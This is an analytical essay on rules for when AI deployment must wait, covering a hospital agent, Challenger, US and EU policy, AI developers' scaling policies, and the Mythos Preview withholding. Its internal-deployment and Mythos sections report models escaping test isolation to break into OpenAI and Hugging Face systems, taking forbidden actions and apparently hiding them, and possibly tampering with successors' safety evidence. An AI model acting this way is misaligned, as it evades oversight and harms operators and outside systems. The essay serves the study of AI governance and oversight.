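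The hospital can use a capability trigger for changes that staff can see at once, such as an update that lets the agent operate a web browser, and a risk threshold for misfiled referrals, which staff can count.

Either kind of trigger can fail to go off if nobody has measured anything. Two rules with the same error limit can treat an untested agent differently. The rule "restrict the agent if it misfiles more than one urgent referral in 10,000" lets it carry on, while "the agent may not file urgent referrals until the team shows that it misfiles at most one in 10,000" makes it wait.

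### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold forecast for the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between the booster's segments and let hot gas escape. Gas had got past the seals on the coldest previous launch, when the joints were at 53°F, and the engineers recommended not flying below that temperature.

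NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F. One of them complained about considering a new launch limit the day before a launch. During a break they had asked for, one of Thiokol's managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

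Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and the others had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said this reversed the usual practice before a flight, when the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The commission later found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The discussion that night focused on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. But even the full record couldn't have proved that a launch near freezing would fail, because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

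When evidence is this thin, the side with the burden of proof loses. The hospital's agent handled 500 urgent referrals without a mistake. If the director must prove that it misfiles more than one in 10,000, the agent goes live, because the director has no errors to cite. If the project team must prove that it misfiles fewer, deployment is delayed, because the team needs another 29,500 referrals without an error.

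The burden of proof also needs a standard. A project team told to "prove that it's safe", without a figure to meet, is in much the same position as Boisjoly. The hospital's standard is at most five misfiled referrals a year at 95% confidence, so the team can plan its tests around that figure. The NASA manager had some reason to complain about a new limit the night before launch, and the remedy is to set the limit months earlier.

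NASA already had a rule that should have forced officials to consider the seal problem. In 1985, after seal damage on an earlier flight, it placed a *launch constraint* on the boosters, which required someone to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before each launch. The booster project's manager waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for approving the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

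In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for the wider process, in which each flight that returned with damaged seals made damage seem more acceptable on the next. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers were mostly following its procedures. If so, telling them to be more careful would probably have changed little. A limit on consecutive waivers, with a requirement to report each one to senior officials, would have had a better chance of working.

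### The US government's rule for its own AI

A rule now in force shows how these clauses work together. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact* uses. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards.

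An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact. One covers patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, so at a federal hospital the presumption would probably apply to deciding how urgent a referral is, but not to booking a routine appointment. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact has to submit the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, so the burden is on whoever wants fewer safeguards.

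Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.

If a high-impact use lacks any of these, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. As with an FDA hold for missing information, nobody has to show that the system is dangerous.

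However, the memorandum sets no pass mark, so it is much better at catching missing tests than bad results. An agency has to run tests, but the official who accepts the risk can sign off regardless of the results. Agencies must also plan to stop using AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the memorandum doesn't define that phrase.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards without switching the system off:

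| Way out | What the agency needs | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use isn't high-impact | Written reasons if the use is on the presumed list, and a public summary | No independent review |
| Run it as a pilot | Certification by the chief AI officer, limited scale and duration, safeguards where practicable | How large or long a pilot may be |
| Get a waiver | A written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification, a public summary | No final expiry date |

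The chief AI officer can waive a requirement only if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision.

### What agencies did after the deadline

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact AI uses in federal agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

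When the deadline passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed no completed independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), had neither posted an update nor replied.

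These are self-reports, and a filled-in field doesn't prove that the test was sound. Even so, the duty to stop seems to have led some agencies to withdraw systems or finish their paperwork, which a recommendation might not have done.

Few agencies used the waivers. FedScoop describes the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The department had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report the waivers they grant, but no government-wide total seems to have been published.

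The low number is less reassuring than it sounds, because agencies had easier ways to avoid the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Some such changes may well be right. One of these two uses, for example, was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant. Changes at DHS are harder to judge. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. Its border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously filled in. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although DHS's own entry listed the tool as operational since September 2025.

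Many reclassifications depend on the words "principal basis". Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer counted as high-impact in 2025. For more than half, agencies said the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. DHS gave the same reason for ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. FedScoop reports that DHS described the tool as producing only standardized address data.

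In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, quotes a policy analyst who objects that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets hired even if a person makes the decision. OPM's position makes sense if the review is independent. But wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammography study even though they saw the scans themselves. At the hospital, if a clerk approved the label "routine" on 150 letters a day, the agent would in practice make most of those decisions, even though the clerk's judgment would officially be their principal basis.

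Outsiders therefore can't easily check a trigger that depends on how much people rely on a system. The hospital's task scores avoid this problem because misfiling an urgent referral scores 3 for harm no matter who signs it off.

OMB doesn't appear to have amended M-25-21. The White House list of OMB memoranda still included it in late June 2026 and showed no later title amending or replacing it, and OPM treated it as current in August. But agencies can loosen their own policies. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a DHS directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a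 rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule".

Taken literally, that would condemn nearly every workable rule, since almost all need exceptions. Bowman's more specific complaints are stronger: the department's privacy and civil rights staff don't have to review a waiver, nobody has to tell Congress or the public about it, and it never expires. It is also odd to let a ban be waived on the same terms as a reporting duty. If the hospital has ruled out letting an AI system allocate its last intensive-care bed, its waiver clause shouldn't apply to that ban.

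### The European proceed-or-not clause

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, contains an acceptance test, which M-25-21 lacks. Its safety chapter covers developers of the most capable models. Signatories must determine that such a model's *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society, are acceptable before they develop it further, put it on the market or use it. If they can't, or expect that they soon won't be able to, they must act before proceeding. That can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then adding safeguards and reassessing the risks.

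The clause applies whenever a developer has not determined that the risks are acceptable, so an unknown risk triggers it just as a high one does. It also covers use inside the company, which a rule limited to product launches would not.

The main weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, largely as tiers of capability, and decides whether it has met them. The Code requires developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty and to justify the decision to proceed in a report to the Commission's AI Office. A developer with lax criteria could still follow the procedure and release almost anything, unless the AI Office objected.

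Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The clause isn't itself law, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one recognized way to show that they do. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce this duty from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A signatory would therefore take a legal risk, as well as break a promise, if it released a model that had failed its acceptance test.

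### Who decides

Managers know the most about a system and usually gain the most from deploying it. M-25-21 creates this conflict for the chief AI officer, who is supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals but also certifies pilots and grants waivers. The independent reviewer can raise concerns but can't block anything.

A board is further from the project, but it learns about it mostly from managers. It can overrule them only if it hears about problems, and at NASA the waivers never reached top officials. Boards also meet too rarely to handle faults that need a quick response. They are better suited to setting limits and reviewing exceptions.

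An outside auditor can check whether the evidence supports what managers told the board. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and a bad report doesn't bind the company unless a rule attaches a consequence to it. A regulator can be independent and have the power to refuse approval, but it may be slow and may depend on what the company shows it, as California's DMV did with Cruise.

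The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, does not rely on a regulator. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

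Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". That fairly describes a voluntary promise, although outside auditors are a real addition if they see enough and can publish their findings. It is too early to judge because the auditors' deadline hasn't passed. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

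The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would give the decision to a regulator instead. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and a new body in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026.

Newman and colleagues favor outside control because food and drug makers aren't allowed to be the only judges of their own products' safety. The comparison is strongest for harms to people who never chose the product. But a regulator that must approve every release will delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and it can't decide well until someone has worked out what evidence it should demand.

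No such regulator would rule on a hospital's booking agent anyway, but the group can still separate the roles. The patient-safety director decides, the chief executive can grant a short exception, the board hears about every exception, and an auditor checks the records. The director's targets and bonuses should not depend on how much AI the hospital adopts.

### A rule for the hospital

The group's rule could read as follows.

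> The agent may draft letters for clerks to send, and book up to 400 routine appointments a day at one site, with a clerk approving each booking. Staff do all other work. The booking limit falls by 100 for each absent clerk, and any clerk may stop the agent. The agent may do more only after the project team shows, to a standard set beforehand, that serious errors will stay within a written limit. Nobody has to prove the agent unsafe to keep the restrictions in place. The patient-safety director decides in writing, and if evidence is missing or the director makes no decision, the restrictions stay. Approval covers one version of the agent and lapses after six months. The chief executive may waive the project team's burden of proof at one site for five working days if waiting would endanger patients more than going ahead. Only the board may renew a waiver. The director reports waivers to the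 board the same day and other decisions quarterly, and an outside auditor checks the records yearly.

The opening clause sets out what the agent may do now, so that deferring urgent referrals doesn't stop the useful work. It gives numbers where M-25-21 has only "limited scale and duration", and it applies even if the deployment is called a pilot. It excludes follow-up tests, although clerks could approve them one by one, because 400 bookings already take nearly all the time the clerks can safely spend on checking. The clause takes effect only once the clerks have passed the remaining oversight tests.

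Reducing the limit when clerks are absent keeps each remaining clerk at 100 checks a day, or 67% of capacity. The new limit is simple enough for a supervisor to work out at eight in the morning. Clerks can stop the agent without permission because a fault could spread while they wait for a manager, whereas a mistaken stop only means making some bookings by hand.

Clause 3 puts the burden of proof on the project team but also fixes the standard the team must meet. For urgent referrals, the team can meet the limit with test cases the agent handles without error, proof that clerks catch enough of the errors, or a combination of the two. A clerk who is worried about the agent can say so without having to gather the kind of evidence NASA demanded from Boisjoly.

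Under the fourth clause, the restriction stays in place if the director does not respond, just as a clinical hold does when the FDA misses its deadline. The director has to give reasons in writing, which also makes it harder to refuse on a hunch.

Each approval covers only one version because the old model's record doesn't establish how a new model will perform. The six-month limit means that someone has to review the approval and decide whether to continue it, even if nobody has reported a change or objected.

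The waiver is for cases such as many clerks suddenly falling ill, when urgent letters would otherwise go unread. Its limits come from the trial, which ruled out a misfiling rate above about 0.6%. All six sites together receive about 1,000 urgent referrals in five working days, so at that rate the agent could misfile six, more than the group tolerates in a year. At one average-sized site it could misfile about one, which is still a serious harm, and the chief executive has to believe that leaving the letters unread would be worse.

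Under the last clause, the board learns of a waiver while it is still in effect, because M-25-21's 30 days would be far too slow for an exception that lasts five days. The auditor should compare the agent's activity log with the written approvals to find work that nobody approved and approvals without evidence. If the auditor finds an approval that the evidence doesn't support, the director should treat that evidence as missing, and the task goes back to the staff.

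## What AI developers' own policies commit them to

The model behind the hospital's agent comes from an AI developer, and the largest developers have published policies on when they would hold a model back. These policies cover catastrophes such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so they don't protect the hospital against misfiled referrals. But the developers had to answer many of the same questions the hospital answered in its rule. They also had to decide what to do if their competitors don't wait, which hardly matters to a hospital.

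### Four policies compared

On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. OpenAI used its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* to rate its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. But two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

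| Developer | What triggers a delay | What counts as enough | Who decides | What lets it proceed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "highly capable" model, in two situations that depend on competitors | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or safeguards as good as competitors' | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Any other competitive situation, if the company judges that the benefits justify the risks |
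| OpenAI | "High" capability before deployment, "Critical" capability during development too | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | A competitor's release of a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaching a "critical capability level" | An adequate safety case for each level reached | A corporate governance body | For security measures, other developers' failure to adopt similar ones |
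| Meta | "High" risk stops a release, "critical" risk stops development | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate" | Senior managers | A finding that the model adds little to what existing tools already offer |

None of these policies states a probability of catastrophe that the evidence has to rule out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A project team can plainly fail to meet the hospital's limit of five misfiled referrals a year, at 95% confidence, but an outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI hadn't minimized a risk sufficiently. In the developers' defense, nobody can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic the way a hospital can count referrals.

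OpenAI has since called for stricter evidence. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet a condition for continuing a run.

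### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic originally promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, with one narrow exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the exception as an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. The new clause, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applied if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its extra contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

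Despite this exception, the May 2025 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would also act as though a model had passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. This put the burden of proof on the company, as the hospital's rule puts it on the project team.

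On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters on what the model reads and writes. The industry recommendations are more ambitious and include security that could withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

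Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did less. It now starts from modest ones and adds more if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't weaken any safeguards already in place.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.4 sets out its commitments as follows.

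| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
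| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Any other case, including a careless competitor close behind | No required delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Below that level, Anthropic commits to certain safeguards and reports, but no clause requires it to delay a model.

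The treatment of missing evidence has also changed. The 2025 version responded to uncertainty about a model with stricter safeguards, whereas version 3.4 requires no delay when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If four competitors have highly capable models and all are careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is only 41%. A single careless competitor would also remove the obligation to delay.

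### The case against pausing alone

One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite, in a February 2026 announcement, was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

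Anthropic also found that governments were acting slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The central reason, though, was a *collective action problem*, in which each party would be better off if everyone held back but may lose by holding back alone. Total risk depends on all the developers, so if a careful company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused may also lose its influence over the industry and government, and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

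A pause makes the world less safe only if it increases other developers' risk by more than the risk it removes, and nobody has measured that effect. Suppose a careful developer's next model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless competitor's carries 3%, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer pauses, its 1% disappears, but the competitor may take more chances once it is in the lead. The total rises if the competitor's risk grows to 4.5%, but falls if it grows only to 3.5%.

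The example also leaves out what a pause might lead others to do. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on a similar effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices. If competitors copy good practices, some might copy a pause, although it would be a much greater sacrifice than most practices require.

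Amodei accepts that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade, because competitors copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices, which are still far from adequate.

### Measuring risk against other developers' models

A company that reasons this way looks at its *marginal risk*, the amount its own model adds to an existing danger. Measuring this is sensible because withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But small marginal risks can add up to a large total. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. Each developer adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the risk from the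 other nine, so all ten could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

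The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve. This makes the marginal risk argument harder to use casually, but the company itself judges whether its role was major.

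OpenAI has a comparable clause. Its original framework ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. After the 2025 revision, Fortune (2025) reported, the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), before lowering its requirements the company would confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

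Keeping safeguards stronger than the competitor's prevents the two companies from taking turns undercutting each other. But if the competitor's model has almost no safeguards, "more protective" is a low standard. The check on overall risk also covers one adjustment at a time, so it could miss the kind of accumulation in the ten-developer example.

### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

Critics saw the 2026 rewrite as a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. For instance, they had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In an earlier exchange, a skeptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger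 replied that the conditions were "very clear".

Mowshowitz thought the rewrite showed that Anthropic has "no commitments, only statements of intent". A promise that a company can drop once competition makes it hard to keep gives the public little protection, because companies are most tempted to take risks when they face competition. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy at all.

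Habryka, one of the critics, thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable" for a company with its aims. But he argued that Anthropic should never have published it and should answer for breaking promises that had won it support. Mowshowitz, another critic, credited the company with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the commitment later.

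The promise constrained Anthropic at least a little. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated them in May 2025. There is much less evidence that the policy would ever have made Anthropic pause. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that it would, but the implied chance on a betting market was near zero by April 2026.

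Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but their view of it improved as they studied the text. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

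They were still seriously concerned that, without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Another concern was that Anthropic would largely set its own goals and judge its own progress. They suggested commitments that one company could realistically make alone, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

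The record since then is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its public goals, a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. In November, Anthropic held back new frontier models, although its policy doesn't appear to have required it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused their general release because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough.

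Anthropic announced a six-week delay at the same time, but reports differ on what it applies to. Johnson calls it a release delay, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks, from November to January, before the main training of its next model. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

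Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is hardly an extended period, and the cost is unclear, since Amodei called the delays costly but Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The episode shows that a company can hold models back without a binding promise, but outsiders can't infer from it when the company will do so again.

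Under another of the November measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is much less than the company asks of everyone: Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He considers a scenario in which six more generations of models are enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

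OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds that no developer would cross without showing adequate safeguards, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the checks.

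### Deployment inside the company

AI developers are usually the first to deploy their own models, and their staff often use them to write code and run experiments before the public has access. A model's worst outcomes are no easier to bound inside the company. Oversight may also be weaker there, because there are no customers to complain and the reviewers are colleagues of the people who want the work done.

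Internal use can also harm outsiders. During OpenAI's internal hacking tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A policy that applied only to public releases would not have covered those tests.

Anthropic's policy recognizes a danger specific to AI companies, that a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence used to judge their safety. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that this won't happen, probably by restricting models' access, reviewing their code and monitoring them. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It plans to describe its models' behavior, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports, so it commits to disclosing how good its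 oversight is, but not to a minimum level of oversight.

The disclosure can also come late. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. If it reaches that conclusion after three weeks of internal use, the model could run for more than seven weeks before outsiders read about the risks. At least 200 employees see the complete reports, and other staff with normal clearance see versions with a few omissions.

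OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability. The 2025 critique welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but found its proposed safeguards against them inadequate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a fuller approach in which the company isolates models during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them. Constantin reports a computing overhead of about 20% for the new monitoring. Google DeepMind's framework also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

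In November, Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model because of weak oversight, and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It has also brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with access similar to an employee's. They can look for problems that Anthropic's own staff have missed or grown used to, but the policy gives them no power to stop an internal deployment.

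## Two cases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra that August, each because its new model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Both companies published their reasons at the time, and outsiders tested both models, so readers can compare the decisions with the companies' policies and with what happened next.

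Both cases involve *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the developers don't know about, and *exploits*, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds general release and gives selected organizations access |
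| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic explained the April decision in its report on Claude Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, the *System Card* (2026). The main reason was the model's hacking skill. In tests, it had found zero-days (previously unknown security flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Defenders can use the same skills, but Anthropic thought attackers would benefit too if anyone could use the model.

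Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require the restriction, as the company states in a footnote to the section on its release decision. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It covered hacking separately from that assessment. Anthropic therefore held back a model that its own rules apparently allowed it to release. That is to its credit, but it also means nobody could have predicted the decision from the policy, and no rule determined what would end the restriction.

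The restriction also applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic's staff had been using early versions for six weeks by then. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. A single day was unlikely to reveal rare faults. Anthropic later reported rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases of them seeming to hide what they had done. Late in its evaluation, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much.

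Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program that gave the selected organizations access. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. So could more than 40 other organizations that maintain important systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

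Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic therefore deferred release of the class as a whole, but it didn't name a test that the safeguards had to pass.

### Whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said

Some people suspected hype. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that Anthropic advertised thousands of serious flaws but gave no count of zero-days in the cybersecurity section of its 244-page system card.

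Anthropic had partly anticipated this complaint. It was keeping most details secret until the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws, but for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later that it had the document in April and didn't invent the finding afterwards. The hash can't show how serious the flaw was, or whether an older model could have found it.

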